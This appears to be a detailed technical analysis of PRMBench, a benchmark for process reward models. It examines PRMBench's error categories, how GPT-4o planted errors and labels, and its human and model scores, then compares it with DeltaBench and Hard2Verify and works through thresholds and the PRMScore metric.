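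GPT-4o replaced the refutation with an incorrect proof that the theorem extends to vector functions. The false step is plausible enough to fool some students, especially since the question asks for a proof and a related inequality does hold for vectors.

But "deception" describes how an error looks to a reader and doesn't identify what is wrong. Most honest mistakes look correct to the person who makes them, and whether one is subtle depends on who is checking. An evaluator could measure subtlety directly, as the share of competent readers who miss the error. The vector proof takes a theorem that is valid for one kind of function and applies it to another, which is Song and colleagues' definition of domain inconsistency. It is a much better example of that category than the invented rule about cube roots.

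Multi-solution consistency tests whether a PRM accepts different valid routes to an answer. It is not an error type, because all its solutions, which were written by the reasoning model QwQ, are correct. In the example, three pencils and an eraser cost $1.24, and five pencils and an eraser cost $1.82. One solution subtracts the equations in dollars and finds that a pencil costs 29 cents. Another converts everything to cents, works more slowly, and checks its answer at the end.

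This is a worthwhile test of false alarms, but a PRM that accepts every step gets a perfect score. It is also narrower than a test of consistency, which would check whether equally good solutions get similar scores. A PRM could score one solution's steps at 0.95 and the other's at 0.55 without losing any accuracy at a threshold of 0.5. Best-of-N selection would then rank the cents solution below the other, even though both are equally good.

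In PRMBench, PRMs score higher on sensitivity than on soundness only because the sensitivity group includes correct alternative solutions. Averaged over 14 released PRMs, the summary score is 69.7 for sensitivity and 60.0 for soundness. The sensitivity score is the mean of 54.4 for missing conditions, 59.5 for traps and 95.3 for correct alternative solutions. Without the correct solutions, it drops to about 57. Song and colleagues left this category out of a companion set of problems in biology, chemistry and physics, and there the PRMs' sensitivity averages are lower than their soundness averages in all three subjects.

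### How far the categories overlap

Steps in three of the four soundness categories are counterfactual by definition. Song and colleagues define empirical soundness in terms of counterfactual steps, and call domain inconsistency and overconfident error special types of them. Contradictory steps, the fourth category, are usually false as well. The table shows which descriptions fit each of the six examples that contain a false step. The yes and no entries are judgements based on the mathematics, and a few are debatable.

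| Faulty step | PRMBench category | False, given the problem | Contradicts an earlier step | Borrows a rule from elsewhere | Ignores a condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 10% fee applies. | Empirical soundness | yes | yes ($1,250, then $1,375) | no | no |
| $x^2 = x - 1$ | Step consistency | yes | yes | no | no |
| $x^3 = \sqrt[3]{x}$ | Domain consistency | yes | yes, by implication | no | no |
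| The product is 12,500. | Confidence invariance | yes | yes | no | no |
| The equation means $|x-3| = 5$. | Prerequisite sensitivity | yes | no | yes | yes |
| The mean value theorem holds for vectors. | Deception resistance | yes | no | yes | yes |

The four soundness examples have identical rows, and so do the two sensitivity examples. On this small sample, the scheme's six names therefore distinguish only two kinds of false step. That division makes sense, because a careful reader can catch the false claims in the soundness examples by comparing them with earlier lines that they contradict, while catching those in the sensitivity examples requires knowing when a rule applies.

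Six illustrative examples can't show how much the full categories overlap, but the definitions themselves overlap. Song and colleagues' paper opens with an example of this, a solution by OpenAI's o1 model in which they say step 5 both conflicts with step 3 and rests on a wrong theory because the model fell into a trap.

Overlapping labels would matter little if each step could have several, but PRMBench gives each solution only one category. A PRM's result on "step consistency" therefore covers only the contradictions that GPT-4o wrote when asked for a contradiction, while contradictions in solutions from other categories count towards those categories' results. A difference of a few points between two soundness categories is thus weak evidence that a PRM has one ability and lacks another.

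### Is a double-check redundant?

Steps that check earlier work are the hardest to classify. Both repeats in the lire solution are presented as checks, and PRMBench labels them negative. The cents solution to the pencil problem has three steps that check its answer, but PRMBench labels all three positive. Removing them would leave the solution correct, so by the definition of redundancy they should be negative too. They are labeled positive because Song and colleagues put the solution in a category that has no negative steps.

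A useful way to judge a check is to ask what would have happened if the earlier work had been wrong. The cents solution puts $p = 29$ into the first equation, $3p + e = 124$, and finds that the eraser costs $e = 37$. That cannot fail, because any price for the pencil gives some price for the eraser. The real test comes when both values go into the second equation. For a general $p$,

$$5p + e = 5p + (124 - 3p) = 2p + 124,$$

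which equals 182 only if $p = 29$. Any other price would have failed, so the check rules out every mistake in the algebra that changes the answer. It would not catch a misreading of the problem, because it uses the same two equations.

Repeating a multiplication is weaker, especially for a language model that can copy the earlier result instead of calculating it again. Suppose a solver gets a calculation wrong 10% of the time, and a repeat reproduces the wrong result in 80% of those cases. If the check never raises a false alarm, the chance of an error after a successful repeat is

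$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.80}{0.10 \times 0.80 + 0.90} \approx 8\%.$$

The repeat has barely reduced the doubt. A check that misses only 5% of errors would reduce it to about 0.6%. These numbers are invented, but the calculation measures by degree what PRMBench treats as yes or no.

Song and colleagues object to redundant steps because they use computation and obscure the main line of a solution. This is a fair argument for PRMBench's labels, since a model that repeats every multiplication does both. The lire solution also contains two repeats that found no error and, in hindsight, added nothing. But a PRM used in search or training should reward checks for their value before the result is known, because in hindsight every check that finds no error is redundant.

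A recheck can also introduce an error, as the false correction to $12,500 does. An evaluator therefore needs to distinguish a check that could have caught an error, a repetition that could not, and a "correction" that introduces one. PRMBench labels only the false correction consistently, because that step is false. Until the labels improve, a low PRMBench score for redundancy could mean either that a PRM fails to penalize padding or that it rewards checking.

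### Other ways to divide errors

Before PRMBench, other work had tried to evaluate reasoning by more than its final answer, including ROSCOE, a suite of metrics that Golovneva and colleagues published in 2022. Song and colleagues describe ROSCOE as based on semantic comparison, and they object that labelled solutions can't cover every valid route to an answer. In the pencil problem, for example, if the short solution in dollars were the reference, the solution in cents would match it poorly at several steps even though it is just as correct.

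ReasonEval, which Xia and colleagues introduced in 2024, scores each step separately for validity and redundancy. PRMBench's instructions for critic models require the same two scores. In one sample answer in those instructions, a repeated "So x = 1250" receives +1 for validity and +1 for redundancy, meaning it is completely correct but completely unnecessary.

A PRM trained on PRM800K's three labels could supply both scores. Let $p_+$, $p_0$ and $p_-$ be its probabilities for the positive, neutral and negative labels. Then

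$$\text{validity} = p_+ + p_0, \qquad \text{redundancy} = p_0.$$

A repeated calculation might get $p_+ = 0.15$, $p_0 = 0.80$ and $p_- = 0.05$, for a validity of 0.95 and a redundancy of 0.80. A miscalculation with probabilities of 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80 would have a validity of 0.20 and a redundancy of 0.10. A PRM that reported only $p_+$ would give them similarly low scores, 0.15 and 0.10. The calculation relies on the neutral label meaning "correct but no progress". PRM800K's other definition also allows the label for ambiguous steps, and if labellers used it that way, the redundancy score would partly measure doubt.

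Two scores also handle circular reasoning better than PRMBench's grouping does, because a step that assumes the conclusion can get a low validity score without anyone having to call it superfluous. But an evaluator needs categories of cause to explain why a step is invalid, since the two scores don't show this.

In *Grounding the Score*, Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026) use such categories for problems with an image. They started from steps labeled incorrect in VisualProcessBench, a set of solutions with human step labels. Gemini-2.5-Pro then assigned each step the one category that best explained the error, and people reviewed a subset of its choices.

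| Category | Cause of the error |
|---|---|
| Visual misinterpretation | misreading or misusing the image |
| Logical error | an invalid deduction |
| Calculation error | an arithmetic or algebraic slip |
| Knowledge error | a wrong formula, definition or fact |
| Incompleteness | a skipped detail or missing justification |

Visual misinterpretation has three subtypes: wrong structure, wrong value and wrong object. Wang and colleagues report that it is the main source of step errors in these solutions. One problem asks where a function is continuous but not differentiable. The graph has its sharp corner at $x = 1$, but the solution places it at $x = -2$ and builds on that error from step 3 to step 6.

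This scheme sorts errors that models actually made, whereas PRMBench sorts errors written to a specification. It can therefore be used to estimate how common each cause is, which PRMBench can't because Song and colleagues fixed the numbers in advance. It has no category for redundant steps, since it only covers steps marked incorrect. It also forces a single choice of cause, which raises the problem of inherited errors again. If a model misreads a corner of a graph and a later step reasons correctly from that misreading, a classifier may count the later step as another misreading, so one mistake can add several errors to the total.

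The visual category earns its place because Wang and colleagues act on it. For each step, the model that writes the solution states which visual fact the step relies on, if any. A separate model lists the facts it can extract from the image, and a matching procedure turns the agreement into a reliability $r$ between 0 and 1. The reward for each step that relies on the image is then multiplied by

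$$\alpha(r) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(r - 0.5)}}.$$

A reward of 0.8 becomes 0.79 at $r = 0.9$ and 0.04 at $r = 0.2$. The score for a step that doesn't use the image stays the same. A near-zero reward on a visual step now indicates doubt about the image, while a strongly negative one indicates bad reasoning.

There is some evidence that this separation helps. Wang and colleagues' verifier has a step-level F1 of 67.5 on VisualProcessBench, which drops to 62.1 without the extracted facts and to 59.8 with the facts scrambled. The gain in step verdicts must come from showing the verifier the extracted facts, because the multiplier is always positive and so never changes the sign of a reward or the verdict at a cut-off of zero. The multiplier matters only for ranking whole solutions, where the size of each reward counts.

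### Choosing types for a purpose

Two error types are worth separating mainly if someone would respond to them differently. A developer who finds that a PRM fails to catch misread graphs can improve the image model, and one who finds that it fails to catch dropped conditions can collect problems with restricted domains. It is harder to think of a remedy for "domain inconsistency" that wouldn't also work for "prerequisite errors", since both involve using a rule where it doesn't apply, so merging them would lose little.

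Tone and subtlety are better treated as properties that any error can have than as separate error types. A category of confident errors can't isolate the effect of confident wording on a PRM's scores, however many examples it contains. An evaluator can isolate it by writing the same false step both plainly and confidently and comparing the scores. The same method works for subtlety, with an obvious and a disguised version of one mistake.

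If the PRM will be used to train a policy, the test should include correct solutions in the policy's own style, with its checks and detours, and should report separately how often the PRM rejects their steps. The closest category in PRMBench is multi-solution consistency, but it is by far the smallest, with 165 solutions, and its score is obscured when averaged with the error-detection scores. For proofs, circular reasoning should have its own category under soundness, because there is no final answer to check that could expose the circularity.

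More types also mean fewer examples of each. With 100 naturally occurring errors, an evaluator can estimate a detection rate near 50% with a standard error of 5 percentage points. If those errors are divided evenly among eight types, each type has about 12 and the standard error rises to about 14 points, which is too large to rank the types unless their detection rates differ greatly. Song and colleagues avoided this shortage by deliberately planting errors of each type, which gave them about 750 solutions per type. But planted types are only as distinct as the instructions that produced them, so it makes sense to have people who haven't seen those instructions sort a sample of the errors. If they can't tell two types apart, the evaluator should report them as one.

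## Building the test solutions and labelling their steps

Song and colleagues planted the errors in PRMBench using a separate prompt for each error type. They gave GPT-4o the prompt and a correct solution, and it wrote both a faulty version and the step labels. Volunteers checked a tenth of the results, so most of the labels depend on GPT-4o having correctly labelled its own changes.

### From a correct solution to a faulty one

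The correct solutions come from PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues' dataset of human step labels. Song and colleagues took fully correct solutions from its training and test sets and dropped the low-quality ones.

Each prompt defines one error type and instructs GPT-4o to write reasoning that looks plausible but is wrong. GPT-4o may change the question, rewrite steps or add new ones. It must return the original and modified versions of the question and solution, a list of the steps it modified, a list of the faulty steps, and a short explanation. Steps listed as faulty are labelled negative, and all others are labelled positive.

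The prompt for redundant steps includes the lire solution as a worked example, and the example's lists of modified and faulty steps contain mistakes. They include "That's the final answer" as both modified and faulty, but its wording is unchanged from the original. The rewriting removed the opening words of step 5, but that step isn't on the list of modified steps.

Song and colleagues then discarded outputs that broke the required structure, for example by leaving a list empty. This filter can't catch a wrong step number, so the lists in the lire example would pass it. That example was in the prompt each time GPT-4o wrote a redundant step, so the model may have repeated the mistake elsewhere. A program that compared the two versions line by line would have found it.

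For the multi-solution cases, QwQ wrote several solutions to the same question, and Song and colleagues removed the unreasonable and incorrect ones. If they filtered mainly by final answer, some steps labelled positive will be wrong.

### What the finished set contains

PRMBench has 6,216 cases and 83,456 step labels. An average case has 13.4 steps, of which 2.1 are faulty, so about 16% of the labels are negative. Song and colleagues built a companion set of 5,504 cases from science problems in much the same way.

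The eight error types have almost equal numbers of cases, which suggests that GPT-4o rewrote the same 760 or so solutions once for each type. The average question length is also almost the same across types, and the lire problem appears in three of the published examples. This is a good design because if a PRM does worse on one type than on another, harder problems are unlikely to be the reason. However, solutions with redundant steps average five more steps than those with circular reasoning, partly because a circular argument can replace the rest of a solution. In the published example, the circular argument shortens the solution from 21 steps to 12.

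Reusing solutions also makes PRMBench's effective sample size smaller than its 6,216 cases. A PRM that handles one problem badly can lose points on eight cases, so treating the cases as independent will underestimate the margin of error.

The design also means that 97% of the cases contain a fault, so a critic model that always assumed there was one would usually be right. ProcessBench, by contrast, includes many flawless solutions.

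### Steps that inherit an error

GPT-4o's instructions allow it to label a step faulty only if it also modified that step. This is a problem because an unmodified step can become wrong if something before it changes.

In the square-root example, GPT-4o changed the question, added a first step and kept the other five steps. The last step still gives −2 as a solution and is an error according to the published explanation. Under the rule, GPT-4o could label this step negative only by listing it as modified, even though its wording is unchanged. The prompt also tells GPT-4o to judge every step against the modified question, so the two instructions conflict here.

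When GPT-4o does rewrite the later steps, it may or may not label them as errors. In the lire solution with the invented 10% fee, three more steps calculate and report $1,375, but the explanation lists only the step that introduces the fee as an error. In the cosine solution from PRMBench's showcase, the negative labels continue two steps beyond those listed in the explanation. A PRM will therefore lose points in some cases whether it flags everything that depends on a false step or only the original mistake.

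### What the volunteers checked

Five volunteers, each with a bachelor's degree or equivalent, checked 10% of the cases, or about 620. They judged more than 92% of these modifications reasonable, meaning that a solver might plausibly have written them and that they were wrong in the way their error type requires. They also judged more than 98% of the modified solutions different from the originals, but this result means little because a solution counted as different if it contained any different statements.

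If 8% of all cases would fail the first question, PRMBench contains about 500 bad cases, which may be implausible, have the wrong type of error or contain no error. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 370 to 630. The estimate assumes that the checked cases were a random sample, that the volunteers judged them correctly and that the failures stayed in the set, although removing the 50 or so that the volunteers found would barely change the total.

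The bad cases may also be concentrated in a few error types. Song and colleagues report only the overall pass rate, which would not show this. A 10% sample contains only about 76 cases of each type, so if half of the 50 failures belonged to one type, about a third of that type's cases would be bad.

A bigger limitation is that neither question was about the step labels. The cosine solution could pass both, even though several of its true statements are labelled negative. The 92% is a pass rate for modifications, so the share of correct step labels could be higher or lower.

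The labels on unmodified steps come from PRM800K's original labellers, who qualified by agreeing with reference labels more than 75% of the time. Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, conclude from this threshold that up to 25% of the labels may be wrong. That is a worst case, because the threshold was a minimum and a disagreement over whether a step is positive or neutral would hardly matter here. But small error rates add up over a whole solution. If the labellers wrongly accepted 1% of steps, about 10% of ten-step solutions would contain an unmarked error.

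### The human score

Song and colleagues asked three volunteers to take the test. The volunteers judged 450 cases and scored 83.8 overall, while the best model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, scored 68.8. There is only weak evidence that 83.8 is the highest score anyone could reach, because only one person judged each case and nothing suggests that the volunteers were expert mathematicians. On the multi-solution cases, the volunteers scored 96.2, while several critic models scored 100.

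The volunteers fell 16 points short of a perfect score, either because they made mistakes or because some labels were wrong. The failure rate from the human check allows a rough test. Suppose that 8% of the steps labelled negative are in fact fine. A perfect judge would accept those steps and catch the other 92% with no false alarms, for an F1 of 95.8 on negative steps. PRMBench's summary score averages this with the F1 on positive steps, which gives about 97.5. If the same number of faulty steps also had positive labels, the perfect judge would still score about 95.

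Bad cases at the rate the volunteers found would therefore explain at most about five of the missing 16 points. The rest must come from human mistakes or from wrong labels that the check didn't cover. Finding out which would take fairly little work. A second person could judge the same 450 cases without seeing the labels, and an expert could then examine every step where both people disagreed with PRMBench's labels.

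The gap between people and models may also be smaller than the published 15 points. The human score of 83.8 matches the mean of the volunteers' averages for simplicity, soundness and sensitivity (81.0, 84.3 and 86.0), whereas the models' overall scores pool the steps from all categories. Averaging Gemini's three group scores the same way gives 71.1. If Song and colleagues did calculate the human score by averaging the groups, the gap is under 13 points when both scores are calculated that way.

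### Planted errors and natural ones

Evaluators who plant errors in a solution know the type of each error in advance, can include as many examples of rare types as of common ones, and can compare the altered solution with the original. Using a language model for most of the process also keeps costs low.

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, object that planted errors may not represent the ones that models make on their own. The wording of some of GPT-4o's errors shows that they were planted, as in the step that begins with "Incorrectly substitute" and the reference to "the mistake" at the end of the cosine solution. *Hard2Verify* also raises concerns about differences between human-written and model-written text, but these hardly apply to PRMBench because a language model wrote PRM800K's solutions too.

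Hard2Verify, the benchmark from the paper of the same name, uses errors that frontier models made while solving recent olympiad problems. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeltaBench, which uses errors from the long solutions of earlier reasoning models.

| | PRMBench | DeltaBench | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
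| Source of the errors | GPT-4o, on request | QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Subjects | mathematics | mathematics, programming, science, general reasoning | olympiad mathematics, mostly open-ended |
| Solutions | 6,216 | 1,236 | 200 |
| Labelled parts | 83,456 steps | sections, 16 per solution on average | 1,860 steps |
| Labellers | GPT-4o | master's and PhD graduates | mathematics experts |
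| Error types | eight, chosen in advance | 23, sorted afterwards | none |

To build DeltaBench, He and colleagues first used automatic checks to select solutions likely to contain errors. Because these solutions average over 4,400 tokens, GPT-4 grouped their steps into sections, each covering one subtask. Annotators then recorded whether each section was correct and whether it was useful, meaning it could help reach the right answer. Unlike PRMBench, DeltaBench labels correctness and usefulness separately.

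The annotators judged 27% of the reasoning not useful, and He and colleagues call this share redundant. It probably includes wrong turns as well as repetition, since neither helps to reach the answer. The annotators judged only 70% of QwQ's reasoning useful, and QwQ also wrote PRMBench's multi-solution cases, where every step has a positive label. Those solutions are correct and DeltaBench's often aren't, so the 70% doesn't apply to them directly. But if even a tenth of QwQ's steps there are superfluous, PRMs are marked right for accepting those steps and wrong for accepting similar ones in PRMBench's redundancy category.

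DeltaBench also indicates how common different natural errors are. In mathematics, reasoning errors made up 25.3% of the total, misunderstandings 15.7% and miscalculations 15.4%. Misunderstanding the problem has no clear counterpart among PRMBench's eight types. Frequencies like these could make planted tests more informative. If $f_i$ is the share of natural errors that belong to type $i$ and $d_i$ is the rate at which a PRM detects that type, its expected detection rate in use is

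$$D = \sum_i f_i d_i.$$

Suppose a PRM catches 80% of miscalculations and 20% of strategic errors. On a test with equal numbers of each planted, it catches 50% of the errors. If strategic errors are four times as common as miscalculations in practice, it will catch only 32%. This calculation is valid only if planted errors are as hard to detect as natural ones of the same type, and that is uncertain.

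Hard2Verify is smaller because each label took much more work. The annotators had the official solutions, and three rounds of review followed the first annotation. The process took over 500 hours, or at least 16 minutes per step. Pandit and colleagues count a step as wrong if it contains a mistake, lacks sufficient justification or derives from an earlier mistake. This is nearly the opposite of PRMBench's rule for unmodified steps, and it helps to explain why 42% of Hard2Verify's steps count as wrong.

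### Results on natural errors

Most PRMs do badly on both sets. On DeltaBench, the best PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, had an F1 of 29.2 for finding faulty sections, compared with 40.8 for the best critic model, GPT-4 Turbo. Hard2Verify uses an F1 that combines accuracy on correct and incorrect steps. The best PRM scored 60.3 on this measure, and GPT-5 scored 85.8. Pandit and colleagues found that the weaker models marked nearly every step as correct.

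Part of the PRMs' difficulty on Hard2Verify may come from the rule for inherited errors. A PRM that judges each step on its own will accept a valid deduction from a false line, and Hard2Verify counts that as a missed error. But the rule doesn't affect the task of finding the first error, and scores on that task are also low. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 on ProcessBench and 37.3 on Hard2Verify. Both benchmarks consist of natural errors, so the drop can't come from a difference between planted and natural ones. Hard2Verify's harder problems, stronger solvers and stricter standard of justification are more likely causes.

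For the same reason, low scores on DeltaBench and Hard2Verify don't prove that PRMBench's errors are unrealistically easy. The benchmarks differ in too many other ways, including solution length and metrics. Rankings are somewhat easier to compare, but the evidence from them is mixed. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scores higher than the 7-billion-parameter version on PRMBench (68.2 to 65.5) and is better at finding the first error in Hard2Verify's solutions. The smaller model scores higher on DeltaBench (29.2 to 26.4) and at judging individual steps on Hard2Verify (42.4 to 35.5).

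A cleaner experiment would use one model's solutions to one set of problems. An evaluator would collect the model's own errors, plant errors of the same types in its correct solutions, and compare how often each PRM catches the natural and planted errors. None of these three benchmarks allows that comparison. Until someone makes it, planted errors are best for comparing a PRM's performance across error types, and natural errors are best for estimating how many mistakes it will miss in use.

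### Overlap with training data

Many developers train PRMs on PRM800K, which is also the source of PRMBench's solutions. A PRM's training data may therefore include a test problem with a correct solution and a positive label on every step. The PRM could then rate the unmodified steps as correct because it has memorized them, or flag a planted step because it is the only unfamiliar one. Either would raise its score even if it were no better at judging reasoning.

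Song and colleagues' results offer a small test of this, though it is inconclusive because it relies on one weak model. They evaluated three 7-billion-parameter PRMs from the Llemma family, one of which is named after PRM800K. That model scored 52.0, and the other two scored 50.5 and 50.3. If it had memorized the approved steps, it should have accepted more of the positive steps than the others did, but it accepted 66.4% of them, compared with 75.6% and 69.9%. It did flag more of the negative steps, which could be because the planted steps were unfamiliar, because human labels are better, or because it gives lower scores in general.

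As a precaution, Pisano and Navigli excluded every PRM trained on PRM800K from their PRMBench evaluation. ProcessBench's overlap with PRM800K comes from problems in the MATH test set, so for that benchmark they removed those problems from the training data and kept the PRMs in the comparison.

Exclusion avoids known overlap, but it leaves PRMs trained on human labels, an important group, without results on PRMBench's error types. It also depends on knowing what a PRM was trained on, yet Pisano and Navigli include Skywork-PRM-7B, whose developers disclosed no details of its training, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, whose training data is not public.

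Removing the overlapping problems would be better where retraining is possible. If PRMBench is based on about 760 solutions, they make up only about 1% of the 75,000 in PRM800K. A developer would also need to remove other solutions to the same problems, since those could reveal the answers, but would probably still have most of the dataset left.

### Labels from a rule

For some problems, a program can label the steps without human or model judgement. Pisano and Navigli did this for planning puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi and Sokoban, in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. At each point in a puzzle, their program tries several random moves. A planner that is guaranteed to find a shortest solution then helps sort each move into one of five classes.

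| Class | Meaning | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Non-executable | The rules forbid the move. | 0 |
| Dead end | The goal is no longer reachable. | 0.25 |
| Backtracking | The shortest way on returns to an earlier position. | 0.5 |
| Suboptimal | The move is allowed but is not part of any shortest solution. | 0.75 |
| Optimal | The move is part of a shortest solution. | 1 |

For example, placing a large disc on a smaller one in the Tower of Hanoi gets 0, and pushing a Sokoban box into a corner that isn't its target gets 0.25. The program produced nearly a million labelled steps from 14,714 puzzles. Whether a move belongs to a shortest solution has a definite answer, unlike whether a line of algebra is redundant.

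The method needs a problem with fixed rules and few enough positions for a planner to search, which excludes most proofs. Pisano and Navigli also used templates to turn the moves into sentences, so the text doesn't read like a model's normal reasoning. These puzzles could be used to test whether a PRM can tell a forbidden step from a wasteful one, but a PRM that succeeds on them might still fail on algebra.

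### A checklist for building a test set

1. Before writing any solutions, decide how to label steps that inherit an error, repeat a calculation or omit a condition.
2. Choose problems that are not in public sets of step labels. Publish a list of the source problems so that developers can remove them from their training data.
3. Use a program to compare the original and modified solutions and find the changed steps. Then check every later step against the modified question, including the steps that didn't change.
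4. Search the planted steps for words such as "incorrectly" and "mistake", and rewrite any that give the error away.
5. Ask two people who haven't seen the generating model's lists to label every step in a random sample of each error type. With 200 solutions per type, an estimated failure rate of 8% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points.
6. Include enough flawless solutions in the same style that a model can't assume that every solution has an error. Check their steps too, as well as their final answers.
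7. Collect some natural errors of each type from the models that the PRM will judge, and compare detection rates on these with the rates on planted errors.
8. Test people and models on the same cases with the same formula, and have at least two people judge each case.
9. When several cases come from one problem, calculate the margin of error from the number of problems.

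## Turning model outputs into verdicts and verdicts into scores

A PRM gives each step a number, while PRMBench labels each step positive or negative. An evaluator therefore has to convert the numbers into verdicts and then combine tens of thousands of verdicts into one score. The method chosen at either stage can change a PRM's result by more than the usual gap between a good PRM and a poor one.

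### Choosing a threshold

A step counts as accepted if it scores above the threshold and as flagged otherwise. Song and colleagues use a threshold specified for each model. A single threshold would be hard to justify, because some PRMs estimate whether a step is correct and others estimate the chance of reaching the right answer.

The cosine solution from PRMBench's showcase, which has eight positive and eight negative steps, shows how much the threshold can matter. Math-Shepherd-7B gave 14 of the 16 steps scores between 64 and 88. At a threshold of 50, it flags only the last two steps and misses seven of the eight negative ones. But most of its scores for positive steps are slightly higher than those for negative steps, so a threshold of 75 separates the two groups quite well.

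| Threshold | Accuracy, Math-Shepherd-7B | Accuracy, ReasonEval-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.0% | 56.2% |
| 75 | 81.2% | 62.5% |

The higher threshold reverses the ranking. This example is one solution with several doubtful labels, and choosing 75 after seeing the labels would be cheating in a real test. But a PRM that does poorly at a fixed threshold may still order the steps well.

Ties with the threshold matter too, because critic models tend to give round numbers. GPT-4o gave a score of exactly 0 to seven steps of the cosine solution. Counting those steps as accepted instead of flagged would reduce its accuracy from 93.8% to 50.0%.

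### Prompting critic models for two scores

Song and colleagues use the same prompt to have every critic model score each step for validity and redundancy, both from −1 to +1. A validity score of 0 means the step is partly correct. The critic must judge each step independently and return two lists, each with one entry per step.

The prompt also contains two worked examples, one of which is the lire solution. The other asks for the probability that the chords AB and CD cross when A, B, C and D are random points on a circle. Its solution claims that the chords cross if C lies between B and D, counting round from A. This is false, because A and B are then neighbours. But the solution counts only two of the six possible orders and still gets the correct answer, 1/3. This example is useful for a critic because the solution reaches the right answer despite a false step.

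Both examples include the problem's answer. If the test prompts also include it, critic models have information that PRMs normally lack, which would make comparisons between the two groups less fair.

The number of examples affects scores only slightly, but enough to change the order of models that score close together. GPT-4o led Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking by 68.1 to 67.8 with no examples, but trailed it by 66.8 to 68.8 with two, the number used in the main results.

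Most PRMs produce only one score, which has to measure both validity and redundancy. For critic models, the redundancy score seems to decide the verdicts in both simplicity categories, redundancy and circularity. This would explain why R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model used as a critic, accepts at least 98% of positive steps in each of the six other error categories but only 29% in the redundancy category and 26% in the circular one. Differences between the steps are unlikely to explain such a drop, because many of them come from the same original solutions.

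A low simplicity score for a critic model may therefore reflect a poor redundancy judgement, which most PRMs never make separately.

### From verdicts to PRMScore

Every verdict falls into one of four groups.

| | Accepted | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Positive step | $a$ | $b$ |
| Negative step | $c$ | $d$ |

Positive accuracy is the share of positive steps that the model accepts, and negative accuracy is the share of negative steps that it flags:

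$$A_+ = \frac{a}{a+b}, \qquad A_- = \frac{d}{c+d}.$$

For negative steps, recall is the same as negative accuracy. Precision is the share of flagged steps that really are negative, $d/(b+d)$. The negative F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, and the F1 on positive steps is defined in the same way. They simplify to

$$F_1^- = \frac{2d}{2d+b+c}, \qquad F_1^+ = \frac{2a}{2a+b+c}.$$

The same number of mistakes, $b + c$, appears in both formulas. The negative F1 is usually much lower because most steps are positive, which makes $d$ much smaller than $a$.

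PRMScore is a weighted sum:

$$\text{PRMScore} = w_1 F_1^- + w_2 F_1^+.$$

All the overall results match equal weights, $w_1 = w_2 = 0.5$, to within rounding, although Song and colleagues describe the weights as designed to maximise the differences between models. GPT-4o, for example, has F1 scores of 46.7 and 86.9, which average to its published PRMScore of 66.8. With equal weights, PRMScore is the same as macro F1.

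For Math-Shepherd's verdicts on the cosine solution, for example, a threshold of 50 gives the counts $a = 7$, $b = 1$, $c = 7$ and $d = 1$. The negative F1 is 2/10, or 20.0, and the positive F1 is 14/22, or 63.6, so the PRMScore is 41.8. Raising the threshold to 75 reduces $c$ to 2 and increases $d$ to 6, which raises the PRMScore to 81.2.

The overall PRMScore pools the steps from all solutions before calculating the F1 scores, so a long solution counts for more than a short one. PRMBench's *PRM Eval ToolKit* (2025) contains the evaluation code and also accepts other models and datasets. Using it is safer than reimplementing the formula when adding a model to the published results.

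### What a guesser would score

About 15.7% of PRMBench's steps are negative. The first four rows of this table show scores calculated with the formulas above for judges that ignore the steps' content, and the last two show published results. MetaMath-7B is a mathematics model prompted as a critic.

| Judge | $A_+$ | $A_-$ | Accuracy | $F_1^+$ | $F_1^-$ | PRMScore | $A_+ + A_- - 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
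| Accepts every step | 100 | 0 | 84.3 | 91.5 | 0 | 45.7 | 0 |
| Flags every step | 0 | 100 | 15.7 | 0 | 27.1 | 13.6 | 0 |
| Tosses a fair coin | 50 | 50 | 50.0 | 62.8 | 23.9 | 43.3 | 0 |
| Flags 15.7% of steps at random | 84.3 | 15.7 | 73.5 | 84.3 | 15.7 | 50.0 | 0 |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 51.5 | 61.1 | 53.0 | 64.9 | 29.2 | 47.0 | 12.6 |
| MetaMath-7B | 90.9 | 9.1 | 79.1 | 88.2 | 11.2 | 49.7 | 0.0 |

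Plain accuracy is a poor measure here because accepting every step scores 84.3%, higher than any of the critic models above. PRMScore fixes that problem but still gives different scores to judges that guess in different ways. The last column checks for signal using Youden's index, which is zero for any judge that is equally likely to flag a faulty step and a sound one.

Math-Shepherd has a lower PRMScore than MetaMath-7B, even though only Math-Shepherd's verdicts contain information about which steps are faulty. It flags 61.1% of negative steps and 48.5% of positive ones, while MetaMath-7B flags 9.1% of each. Math-Shepherd's PRMScore is low because it flags about half of all steps when fewer than a sixth are negative.

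Song and colleagues list a random judge with 50% accuracy on each type of step and a PRMScore of 50. At PRMBench's share of negative steps, those accuracies give 43.3. But 50 does have a use as a baseline. If a guesser flags a share $f$ of all steps and a share $n$ are negative, its expected PRMScore is approximately

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{2nf}{n+f} + \frac{2(1-n)(1-f)}{(1-n)+(1-f)}\right].$$

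This average is highest at $f = n$, where the two F1 scores are $n$ and $1-n$ and the average is 50. A model therefore needs some ability to tell the steps apart to score clearly above 50, but it may have that ability and still score below 50.

On that basis, Song and colleagues' claim that some models do worse than random guessing is wrong for the overall results, where the lowest index is MetaMath-7B's 0.0. It does hold in some categories. On domain inconsistency, for example, the PRM Llemma-MetaMath-7B accepts 77.5% of the negative steps and only 68.0% of the positive ones, for an index of −9.5.

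They also describe Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking's 68.8 as only marginally better than random guessing, which understates its performance. The model flags about 171 steps in every 1,000, and about 78 of those are negative. A random guesser that flagged the same number would find 27. Gemini still misses half of the negative steps, which is a serious weakness.

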